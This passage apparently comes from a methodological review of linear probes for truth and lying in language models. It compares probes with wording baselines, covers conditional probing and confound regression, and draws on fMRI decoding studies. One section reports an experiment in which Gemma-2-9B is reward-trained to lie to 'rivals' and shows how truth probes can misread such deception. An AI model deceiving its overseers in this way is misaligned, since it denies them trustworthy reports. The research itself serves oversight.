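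For truth, the paper uses accuracy and estimates the floor by training classifiers on single words, word pairs, and runs of two to four characters. These classifiers use no language model and are trained only on the probe's training statements. The paper sets the ceiling at 1, because the statement and the facts determine the label. A probe with 97% accuracy and a floor of 49% therefore has U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

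The model computes its activations from the words, and Pimentel and colleagues show that activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. Someone with a complete table of facts could label every statement correctly from its words alone. But a classifier trained on a few thousand sentences about other cities can't learn from them that Denver is in the United States. The floor measures what a classifier can learn from the wording and those training sentences, and the headroom above it is what the model can add through its knowledge or computation.

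### Truth probes against their wording

These are the baseline accuracies for Marks and Tegmark's datasets when the training and test statements come from the same dataset. Guessing is right 50% of the time, or 51% for the two sets of translations.

| Statements | Accuracy from wording alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 46% | 40–52% |
| Negated cities | 45% | 39–50% |
| Spanish–English translations | 65% | 52–76% |
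| Negated translations | 49% | 38–62% |
| "Larger than" | 99% | 97–100% |
| "Smaller than" | 97% | 96–99% |
| Two city claims joined by "and" | 56% | 50–62% |
| Two city claims joined by "or" | 53% | 48–59% |
| Companies | 53% | 46–59% |
| Common claims | 62% | 59–65% |
| Counterfactual variants of facts | 53% | 52–54% |

Wording alone barely predicts truth in most of these datasets, except for the number comparisons. If the numbers in a dataset stop at ninety-nine, for example, a classifier can learn that statements containing "larger than ninety" are usually false. Even perfect accuracy from a truth probe trained and tested on such statements would be little evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. The common claims have a weaker cue, but it still matters. A probe with 70% accuracy on them would be 40% of the way from chance to a perfect score, but only 21% of the way from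 the floor of about 62% that wording alone achieves.

Transfer between datasets is a better test, because wording cues from one dataset seldom help on another. Here the paper trained its wording classifiers on the same statements as Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
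| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the last two rows, the wording classifiers do worse than chance because what they learned is wrong for the new statements. The negated city statements repeat every pairing of city and country with "not" inserted and the label flipped, so a classifier that memorised the pairings mislabels the new statements. A true floor can't be below chance, since the best predictor could always ignore its inputs and guess.

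The paper therefore doesn't compute U for these two rows. With a floor of 0%, the 70B model's 55% would give a U of 0.55, which would suggest that the probe had recovered half the headroom, even though it barely beat guessing. It makes more sense to compare accuracy directly with both chance and the floor. The 13B model's 75% on negated cities clearly beats both. The 70B model's 37% is about what a classifier gets by memorising pairs, although the kind of direction Bürger and colleagues proposed, which reverses its meaning under negation, would also explain it.

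### How truth compares with other probe targets

*How High Is 0.6?* applies the same method to three other well-known claims about what models represent. Probes on Llama 2 had predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.88 for the 7B model and 0.91 for the 70B model. Predicting from the spelling of the names alone gives an R² of 0.61, but the probes still close 70% and 77% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the spelling baseline scores 0.33, while the probes score 0.22 for the 7B model and 0.36 for the 70B model, so these scores are no evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

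Othello-GPT is a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs. A classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips predicts the state of a square with 80% accuracy. A linear probe that sorts squares into black, white and empty gets only 74%. A linear probe that instead sorts them into "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, gets 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The second probe's result is therefore much better evidence that the network tracks the board.

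The least convincing case is the claim that a chatbot forms an internal representation of its user. Probes predicted users' gender from Llama 2's activations with 94% accuracy and their age group with 98%. A classifier given only the conversation text scored 92% and 98%. Language models wrote these conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text often made the attribute obvious. The chatbot may still represent its users, but these scores can't establish that it does.

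Truth probes compare well with the other probes because wording predicts truth no better than chance in the two successful transfer tests. The probes could therefore improve on the wording baseline by up to 50 percentage points, and they achieve nearly all of that improvement. This advantage comes as much from the transfer tests as from truth itself, because a probe trained and tested on number comparisons would have almost as little room to improve on wording as the probe for a user's age.

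The result also does not carry over to probes that predict whether a model's own answer will be correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared such a probe with classifiers that used only the prompt and the question's category, and the category largely determined how hard the question was. The probe scored 2.4 points higher than the best of these classifiers, which is within the variation between test folds. Another probe, which distinguished refusals from made-up answers, scored 7.4 points higher than a classifier that used the words of the prompt.

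A classifier built on short runs of words and letters is also a fairly weak baseline, and a better classifier could raise the floor and lower U. *Structured but Silent* (2026) went further by including sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model trained to summarise a text's meaning. On 220 user requests with deliberately misleading wording, its probes predicted which capabilities a request called for with 79.1% accuracy, compared with about 62% for the text-based classifiers. Sentence embeddings would be harder to interpret as a baseline for truth, because the model that produces them may have learned some facts. A high score from them would therefore not prove that a truth probe relies on superficial cues.

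### Adding the activations to the baseline

Comparing the probe's score with the floor can miss information that the activations add to the wording when the two are informative about different statements. Suppose half the test statements are number comparisons and half are translations. The wording perfectly predicts which number comparisons are true but is useless for the translations, so the floor is 75%. If the activations at some layer are useless for the number comparisons but perfectly predict which translations are true, the probe also scores 75%, and U is 0.

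Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the second probe the baseline as well. With B for the baseline features and H for the activations, they compute

gain = score of a probe on B and H together − score of a probe on B alone.

In the example, a probe with both inputs could get everything right, for a gain of 25 points. If the score is the negative log loss, the gain estimates

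I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H),

where H_V is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family V can reach when it predicts the label Y from the inputs after the bar. V might be all linear probes, for instance. This restriction is important because an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but a linear probe could hardly use it.

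Conditional probing changed some conclusions about where models keep grammatical information. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer successor to BERT, subtracting the word vectors' score suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors fades, while the part that depends on context persists into deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same pattern.

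*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a problem closer to truth probing, predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. Adding the activations to the model's output probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. But when the baseline also included six features of the question, the gain shrank to about 0.05, too small to tell from the data whether it was real. The activations alone scored 0.683 and the full baseline 0.681, so simply subtracting one score from the other would have suggested almost no gain.

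In the same study, the activations had 24,576 entries and the baseline only a handful, so the combined probe gave the baseline features almost no weight and behaved as if they were missing. Compressing the activations before adding the baseline features fixed this.

Conditional probing has no ceiling, so a change in the data can look like a change in the network. *How High Is 0.6?* trained small networks to pool the results of several scientific studies and probed how precise the pooled evidence was. When the studies became noisier, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the network was still recovering about 95% of it. Dividing the conditional gain by the headroom combines the two methods. With ideal predictors, this ratio is never lower than U, so a high U is stronger evidence for a probe than a low U is against it.

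### Beating all three baselines

If a truth probe has high selectivity or is tested only on new entities, memorised items can't explain its accuracy. If it also clearly outscores probes trained on random networks and a classifier trained on the wording, neither the network's architecture nor the wording cues in its training statements can explain its accuracy. The likely explanation is that the model learned something related to the label and that its activations make this available to a probe of that type. These results together are much more informative than a score above 50%.

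Experiments on Llama 2 compared truth probes with classifiers that saw only the wording of the statements, while separate experiments on Llama 3.1 compared them with probes on a network with random weights. Even a single probe that passed every test might be detecting how likely a statement is to appear in ordinary text. A trained model also learns this likelihood, but a random network doesn't, and a classifier can't learn it from a few thousand sentences.

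## Which variable the probe tracks

Even a probe that beats all the baselines could be detecting a variable other than truth, and likelihood is only one candidate. Ritchie and colleagues argue that neuroscientists likewise rarely know what information a decoder uses, even in brain areas they understand well. For example, classifiers read the direction of a moving pattern more accurately from V1 than from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. One group got 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, even though most cells in V5/MT+ respond to direction and fewer than half of those in V1 do.

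### What orientation decoders use in V1

Haynes and Rees's decoder, which distinguished left-tilted from right-tilted gratings, is the best-studied case. Its voxels were several times wider than the patches of neurons that respond most strongly to a given tilt, so researchers had to explain why it worked.

Haynes and Rees thought that each voxel contains, by chance, slightly more neurons that prefer one orientation than another, and that the classifier adds up these small imbalances. That would mean fMRI can pick up detail finer than a voxel, which is why the result caused excitement. Another explanation is that V1 responds more strongly to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze. A left-tilted grating points roughly towards the centre in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, and a right-tilted one does so in the other two quarters. The classifier would then only need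 to compare large regions of V1. A third possibility is that the classifier picks up effects at the edges of the stimulus.

*Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) tested the third explanation with a computer model of V1. At each location, the model summed the responses of neurons tuned to all orientations, which should cancel any preference for one of them. The simulated voxels still preferred stripes that pointed towards the centre of gaze. This happens because ending a grating at an edge, whether abruptly or gradually, adds other orientations and stripe widths to the image there. What it adds depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge.

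The model predicted that a different aperture would change the voxels' preferences. Roth and colleagues scanned 13 people looking at the same gratings through either a set of rings or a set of wedges. Classifiers did well when trained and tested on the same aperture, but accuracy fell below chance when they were trained on one and tested on the other. Shifting the orientation labels by 90 degrees brought accuracy almost back to its original level. A decoder that relied on the tilt of the stripes would have transferred without the shift, so this one mostly depended on how the stripes met the aperture.

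This did not settle the dispute. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* had already argued against an explanation based only on large-scale preferences. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017) used pairs of spirals whose lines cross at right angles everywhere but make equal angles with the direction of the centre of gaze, so a preference for that direction can't distinguish them. It presents its results as evidence that fMRI is sensitive to fine detail. Roth and colleagues found no sign of fine-scale information even with voxels 0.9 mm wide, though they could not rule it out. Part of the large-scale preference may also be real, since *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (2022) found such a preference using natural scenes.

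Haynes and Rees showed that V1 responds differently to two gratings that people can't consciously tell apart. That conclusion holds whether the decoder used the gratings' stripes or their edges, but a claim about how V1 encodes orientation depends on which one it used.

### A lie detector that also detected selfishness

Lying often comes with arousal, weighing risks and guessing what someone else believes, so a lie decoder could be detecting any of these. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned people playing two games designed to separate lying from selfishness, and analysed data from 33 of them.

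In both games, the participant saw two ways of dividing money, for example $10 for themselves and $7 for another player, or the reverse. The participant sent a message to influence the other player, who then chose between the options without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the message was a checkable claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, it only stated a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". A participant could be equally selfish in both games but could lie only in the deception game.

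Lee and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the brain activity of 32 people playing the deception game, tested it on the remaining person, and repeated this for everyone. Each test used two images of the person's brain activity, one averaged over lies and one over truthful messages. The predictor correctly identified which was which for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%).

They then applied the predictor to the control game, where nobody could lie. It separated selfish from generous choices with 69.7% accuracy (23 people). With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference between 26 and 23 is weak evidence that the predictor worked equally well in both games. More damagingly, it did no better than chance at distinguishing individual lies from choices that were merely selfish. Most of what it had learned was apparently common to both games.

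To remove the shared signal, Lee and colleagues developed a method called dual-goal tuning. Let b be the predictor's weights, one for each voxel. Let X₂ be the brain images from the control game and Y₂ the choices, both shifted to have a mean of zero. The vector C₂ = X₂ᵀY₂ then records how each voxel varied with selfishness, and the predictor's scores vary with selfishness in proportion to b·C₂. The correction is

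b′ = b − λ (b·C₂ / C₂·C₂) C₂.

With two voxels, b = (3, 1), C₂ = (1, 1) and λ = 1, the new weights are (1, −1). A selfish choice raises activity in both voxels equally, so it no longer changes the score. Lee and colleagues adjusted λ until the scores stopped predicting selfishness in people left out of training.

The corrected predictor could still detect lies, with a single-trial AUROC of 0.560, compared with 0.566 before the correction. Its correlation with selfish choices was close to zero. It could also separate lies from merely selfish choices with an AUROC of 0.533, which is significantly above chance but far too low for a practical lie detector. Three other methods failed this test: removing the voxels most related to selfishness, labelling all control trials as truthful, and regressing out the control-game choices.

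After the correction, the left occipital pole, a visual area, no longer predicted lies well. The superior frontal gyrus, which earlier research had linked to deception, still did. Lee and colleagues warn that even this signal may not be specific to deception. Only the deception game had messages that could be true or false, so the area might be involved in checking whether messages are true.

### Likely answers and true answers

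Language models learn by predicting text, so a truth probe could be tracking how likely a statement is instead of whether it is true. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, varied the two separately. They measured the probability the model gave each possible answer to a question, then trained linear probes to score correct answers above wrong ones. One training set contained pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a much higher probability, and the other contained pairs in which it gave the wrong answer a much higher probability. The correctness labels were accurate in both.

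On the same new questions, probes trained on the first training set beat a simple rule that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log-probability. This held for all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. Probes trained on the second training set did worse than the rule in all 12.

Yu and colleagues trained another group of probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer in each pair the model considered more probable. On multiple-choice science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the simple rule. A probe's accuracy at picking correct answers is therefore not evidence that it learned correctness from its labels.

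However, these experiments do not separate likelihood from what the model "believes". The probabilities that a model assigns to answers are a reasonable measure of which one it believes. The labels in the second training set contradicted that belief, so they would also mislead a probe trained to detect it. A better test would use sentences that are likely as text but that the model can identify as false.

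Negated statements help to some extent in separating truth from likelihood. "The Spanish word 'gato' does not mean 'cat'" is false, but a model may assign it a higher probability than the true version with "dog", because "gato" and "cat" appear together so often. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on plain and negated statements about cities, and these probes transferred almost perfectly to negated translations. A probe that only measured the likelihood of the sentence would probably have done much worse.

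### Characters and their contexts

Chat models can play characters, so a truth probe might track what the current character would believe rather than what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning to make Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, ten of them real people such as Darwin. For each character, they compared two sets of false statements on similar topics. The character would have believed the statements in one set, which for Darwin included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and would have rejected those in the other. A probe that tracks only truth should treat the two sets alike, because both are false.

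Researchers trained truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's data and had the model play 15 characters through prompting or fine-tuning. For all 15, the probe scores for falsehoods the character believed rose relative to the scores for falsehoods the character rejected. The probes are therefore sensitive to what a character would endorse, or to something related to it.

The change was small, though. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model on answers given in character raised the score of falsehoods the character believed by 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The probes mostly followed modern knowledge, even when the model spoke convincingly as the character.

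The 0.43 is also odd because, if fine-tuning added only 0.05, these false statements must have scored about 0.38 before the model was fine-tuned to play anyone. The probe may score claims somewhat higher when many texts have asserted them. Or the scale may not work well for these statements, because Sturgeon and colleagues calibrated it on different ones.

The experiment also leaves open whether the probe responds to the character's beliefs or to how well a statement fits its context. When the model plays Darwin, a claim that Darwin would accept also fits the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. To tell these apart, a researcher could put "Paris is in Japan" after a travel guide that treats Paris as a Japanese city, with no character involved. If the probe's score for the sentence rose while the model still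 answered direct questions about Paris correctly, the probe would be responding at least partly to the context.

### When there are no labels

Contrast-consistent search is more prone to tracking a rival variable than probes trained on labels are, because it uses no labels and any feature that flips between the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question satisfies its training objective.

Suppose a character, Alice, gives her opinion before each question, and she is right half the time. "This answer agrees with Alice" is true of exactly one answer in each pair. Subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations doesn't remove this feature, because Alice says yes about as often as no. A probe that detects agreement with Alice would satisfy the objective perfectly but be only 50% accurate. A truth probe would satisfy it too, so which one training finds may depend on which feature is more prominent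 in the activations.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) discussed this kind of ambiguity in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Truth labels don't always remove it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) constructed a case in which a researcher has perfectly accurate labels and still can't tell what the probe has learned.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

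In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give allies the correct bit and rivals the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
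| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who has never caught the model lying might train a truth probe on ally trials only. On those trials, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer, so training a probe to predict one is the same calculation as training it to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials or testing the probe on held-out ones would not show which of the two it tracks.

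On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison that the AUROC counts, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit.

If the probe scores 0.1 as a detector of truth, it must score 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, to play this game, and the model ended up lying on every rival trial in the evaluation. Across three training runs, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, using activations from the final layer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 on the same held-out activations. The true bit could therefore still be decoded, and the low score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth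 from the probe.

Jayabahu notes that this resembles Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, with rivals in place of negated sentences. A probe fitted on ally trials can pick up both the true bit and the prescribed answer, which push its score in opposite directions on rival trials. The ranking is correct if the true bit affects the score more and reversed if the prescribed answer does.

The identical labels make a reversal possible, but whether it happens depends on the activations, and both outcomes occurred. In the models where the final-layer reading was reversed, probes fitted on ally trials often read the true bit perfectly at earlier layers. Two other models never learned to lie properly and gave rivals the same answer every time. Their final-layer ally probes were not reversed on rival trials, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

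The study's most important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial could read the bit by layer 4, so it may have found a stored copy of the input. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But this model lied to rivals only part of the time, and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about such a bit failed.

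The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had more data, about 700 examples against about 350 for the probe fitted on ally trials alone, so Jayabahu can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The larger set also included rival trials labelled with the true bit, and someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may have no comparable data.

### Refitting the probe can change the answer

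Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts or stages of training, and many train a new probe for each condition. A change in the score could then come from a change in the model's activations or from the new probe tracking a different variable.

Jayabahu tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Probes refitted on ally trials for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one version, the refitted and frozen probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Two versions made the model lie about equally often, on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

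A frozen probe can fail even when the model still encodes the variable. When Jayabahu took probes from the game with the stated bit and applied them to the queue version, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model, although refitted probes reached 1.000. The bit apparently lay along a different direction in the queue version. Reporting results from both frozen and refitted probes helps readers judge how much of a difference comes from refitting. Sturgeon and colleagues reported both for models whose fine-tuning had made them broadly malicious. With retrained probes for Llama 3.3 70B, false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. The original model's probe gave shifts at least as large, so retraining the probe did not create the effect.

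### Testing where the variables disagree

Jayabahu's rival trials, Lee and colleagues' control game and Roth and colleagues' apertures were all informative because they included cases where the variable of interest and its rival lead to different predictions. Without such cases, even a large test set can't show which of the two the probe tracks, however accurate the probe is.

Suppose a rival variable matches truth for 950 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that tracks only the rival will be 95% accurate overall but wrong on all 50 of the remaining statements, where a perfect truth probe would be right. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on those 50 separately. A score near 50% on them would suggest that the probe mixes the two variables or depends on something else.

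| Rival variable | Cases that separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of the text | Widely repeated falsehoods, and true statements that sound odd |
| Prescribed answer | Tasks in which the model should answer falsely |
| Fit with the context | A false statement after a passage that assumes it is true |
| Beliefs of a played character | Falsehoods the character accepts and falsehoods the character rejects |
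| Another person's opinion | Questions which that person answers wrongly |

These cases only work if the model has learned the truth. If it has learned a popular misconception instead, a high probe score for that misconception may accurately reflect what the model represents as true. A researcher can check this beforehand by prompting the model about each statement in a neutral context.

For some lie detectors, it is easy to calculate how many separating cases there will be. Researchers often train these probes to distinguish activations under an honest instruction from activations under a deceptive one, and then treat the result as a detector of lies. If both instructions are equally common, the label "deceptive instruction" agrees with the label "the model lied" on a share of trials equal to

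γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of rival trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and no trial could show whether the probe detected lying or the instruction. To expect 25 trials on which the labels disagree, a researcher needs 25/(1 − γ) trials, which is 500 when γ is 0.95. An obedient model is therefore a poor choice for testing this kind of lie detector.

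### Regressing out a rival variable

Sometimes a researcher has already collected the data, and the rival variable merely correlates with truth. Brain imaging researchers usually try to remove such a variable, called a confound, statistically. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tested how well this works by trying to decode sex from structural brain scans of 217 people while controlling for brain size, since men have larger brains on average.

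Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the variables that might explain the result. Snoek and colleagues did this with brain size alone and predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). The equivalent for a truth probe is to check how well a statement's log-probability predicts whether it is true.

Adding a confound to the decoder's inputs doesn't control for it, because the decoder can then use it directly. Conditional probing corrects for this by subtracting the performance of a decoder given only the confound.

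Another approach is to discard cases until the confound and the label are no longer correlated. Snoek and colleagues had to drop 40% to 46% of their participants to do this. They expected accuracy to fall, since the decoder could no longer use brain size, but it often rose. Using simulations, they found that this happened because the procedure tends to discard the cases that are hardest to classify. A researcher who discards statements until truth and likelihood are uncorrelated risks the same bias. Writing a balanced set of statements in advance avoids this.

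The most common method is confound regression. For each voxel, or each entry j of an activation, the researcher fits a line that predicts its values X_j from the confound C, and keeps only what the line doesn't explain:

β̂_j = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀX_j, then X_j,corrected = X_j − Cβ̂_j.

Snoek and colleagues found that regressing a confound out of the whole dataset once, before cross-validation, can push accuracy significantly below chance. Suppose the confound matches the label perfectly. Each corrected activation entry then has the same average for true and false statements across the whole dataset. If true statements average slightly higher than false ones in the training set, they must average lower in the test set, so a probe that learns the training pattern will tend to get the test statements wrong. The problem grows with the number of entries and with the correlation between confound and label,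 which makes it a particular concern for activations with thousands of entries.

Estimating β̂_j from the training data in each fold and using the same values to correct the test data eliminated the below-chance scores. Snoek and colleagues concluded that, of the methods they tested, only this one controlled for confounds properly.

Even correct regression can mislead researchers about whether a probe tracks truth. It removes everything in the activations that varies linearly with the confound, including any truth signal that does too. If a probe's accuracy falls after a researcher regresses out likelihood, the probe may have relied on likelihood, or the correction may have removed much of the truth signal. Linear regression can also leave some of the confound behind. If an activation entry is high for both very likely and very unlikely statements, the fitted line may be flat, so the correction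 would remove nothing, but a nonlinear probe like Azaria and Mitchell's could still use that entry.

Regression can't separate two variables that match perfectly. On Jayabahu's ally trials, regressing out the prescribed answer would also remove all linear information about the true bit, whichever of them the activations encode. The researcher would need rival trials to tell them apart.

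## Whether decodable information is read out downstream

Even if a truth probe detects truth itself and not a rival variable such as likelihood or context, the layers after the probed one might not use this information, so it would not affect what the model writes. Neuroscientists call the use of a signal by later stages readout. Many of them assumed that if a linear decoder can extract a signal, later stages must use it.

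### The argument for the decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues found that researchers often relied on the decoder's dictum without defending it, so they reconstructed the argument themselves:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from patterns of brain activity, those patterns contain information about the conditions.
2. If the brain encodes something in a population code, meaning a pattern across many neurons, then some decoder must be able to recover it.
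3. A pattern represents what it carries information about, provided the information is in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. Neurons add up weighted inputs, much as a linear classifier does, so the classifier can stand in for the brain's own readout.
5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode something from a pattern, this is good evidence that the pattern represents it.

The second premise implies that whatever the brain encodes is decodable, but the dictum requires the converse, that whatever is decodable is encoded. The fourth premise has to supply that step, which is why the argument depends on the classifier being linear. Neuroscientists already agreed that a powerful nonlinear classifier can extract information that the brain could never use.

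Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A classifier will use any weighted combination of voxels that separates the conditions, whether or not any neuron computes that combination. The orientation decoders that relied on the edges of a grating are one example. Ritchie and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a classifier reliably decoded a condition that the simulated brain did not encode in a pattern across voxels.

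A linear probe on a language model can likewise pick up information that the next layer does not use, since it has thousands of activation entries to combine. It can also miss information that a nonlinear next layer could extract. The probe's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to what that layer reads out.

The dictum does not always hold, even for the areas where decoding works best. fMRI classifiers decode the direction of motion better from V1 than from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. According to imaging research cited by Ritchie and colleagues, this may be because fMRI can detect a direction-related bias in the responses of V1 and its neighbours but not in those of V5/MT+. If so, the ranking of the two areas depends on what the scanner can pick up.

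This defence also implies that poor decoding is evidence that an area lacks the information, which recordings from macaques contradict. Single neurons in the monkeys' anterior face patches respond differently to different individuals' faces, yet fMRI classifiers could not decode whose face the monkey was seeing. de-Wit and colleagues think the likely reason is that neurons with different preferences are evenly mixed, so every voxel gives about the same average response to every face. Language model researchers don't have to average over neurons, but they face a similar problem if they average activations over many tokens before probing.

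### Signals need a receiver

de-Wit and colleagues base their own criticism on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a transmitter sends a signal over a channel to a receiver. Their example is a thermostat. A temperature gauge controls the current in a wire, and the heater is on while the current flows. An engineer who measures the current learns what the heater will do. But suppose each pulse of current instead switches the heater from on to off or from off to on. The same pulse now has opposite effects depending on the heater's state, so the engineer can't interpret the current without knowing how the heater responds to it.

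In decoding studies, the experimenter is usually the one reading out the information. A V1 decoder may combine voxels from all of V1, but no neuron in V2, the next visual area, could do the same calculation, because each one gets input from only a small part of V1.

Maps in the visual cortex are another signal that experimenters can read more easily than the brain can. Neighbouring points in an image activate neighbouring points in V1, so an experimenter can use the location of the activity to work out where an object is. It's unclear how another brain area could use the physical position of a V1 neuron. A patient with brain damage, known as DF, has intact maps in V1 but is severely impaired at judging the relative positions of objects.

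The objection about V2 is weaker for most truth probes. A probe on one layer and token reads a single vector, and the next layer receives that whole vector at the same token. But a probe that combines activations from several layers or tokens may use a combination that no single component receives. In most current models, tokens can also draw only on earlier tokens. If a statement ends the prompt, only later layers at its last token and any tokens the model then generates can use the activation there.

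### Correct and incorrect trials

If a signal drives behaviour, it should be weaker or different when a person makes a mistake. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, tested this by having people distinguish three categories of shape. They found category information in both retinotopic cortex, the visual areas that preserve the layout of an image, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds to the shapes of objects. Only the LOC pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones. They concluded that the brain reads out the LOC pattern to perform the task, but not the retinotopic one.

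The result for the LOC is reasonably good evidence. A lapse of attention could both weaken the LOC's pattern and cause a mistake, but it would probably weaken the retinotopic pattern too.

The conclusion about retinotopic cortex is harder to defend. Nobody could do the task without a retina, yet the retina's signal might be equally good on correct and incorrect trials if the mistakes happen later in processing. The same could be true of retinotopic cortex. De-Wit and colleagues point out that the LOC may construct its representation of shape from the patterns in these earlier areas. They also ask which area could combine signals from the whole LOC, as the classifier did.

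Ritchie and colleagues give another reason to think that predicting behaviour isn't enough. Activity in V1 predicts whether a person will experience certain visual illusions, but V1 mostly encodes simple features such as brightness and orientation. V1 may influence later areas without representing the illusion itself. An area can also carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that no later area reads.

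### Distance from the boundary

Ritchie and colleagues prefer tests that predict behaviour from a psychological model of how people make decisions. In signal detection theory, an observer compares the evidence with a threshold and decides faster when the evidence is further from it. A linear classifier has the same structure. The distance of an activity pattern x from its boundary is

distance = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖,

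where w is the vector of weights and b the constant. If the brain makes its decision in a similar way, people should categorise an object faster when its pattern lies further from the boundary. Carlson and Ritchie found this relationship in two studies, using fMRI in one and magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, in the other.

This is a stricter test than asking whether decoding is better on correct trials, because it makes a prediction for every object. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the information in such cases can hardly be in the wrong format, since its format predicts behaviour. That seems too strong, because an unusually clear photograph might produce a well-separated pattern in many areas and also a fast response, even if the response depended on only one of those areas. Comparing repeated presentations of the same photograph would help rule this out.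 Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that these results aren't enough to establish what the brain represents.

A language model does the same amount of computation for an easy one-word answer as for a hard one, so it has no reaction time to predict. The closest equivalent is the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". A researcher could check whether this difference is larger for statements further from a truth probe's boundary. But as with clear photographs, an easy statement may increase both the distance and the difference, even if the model doesn't use the information the probe decodes.

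### Information that a task does not need

With artificial networks, researchers can make a property useless during training, then check whether a probe still finds it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on pairs of sentences to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both kinds of network for tense.

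In the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, the probe was 82.2% accurate after past-tense training and 82.4% accurate after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from using word vectors already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61%, again almost the same for both kinds of training.

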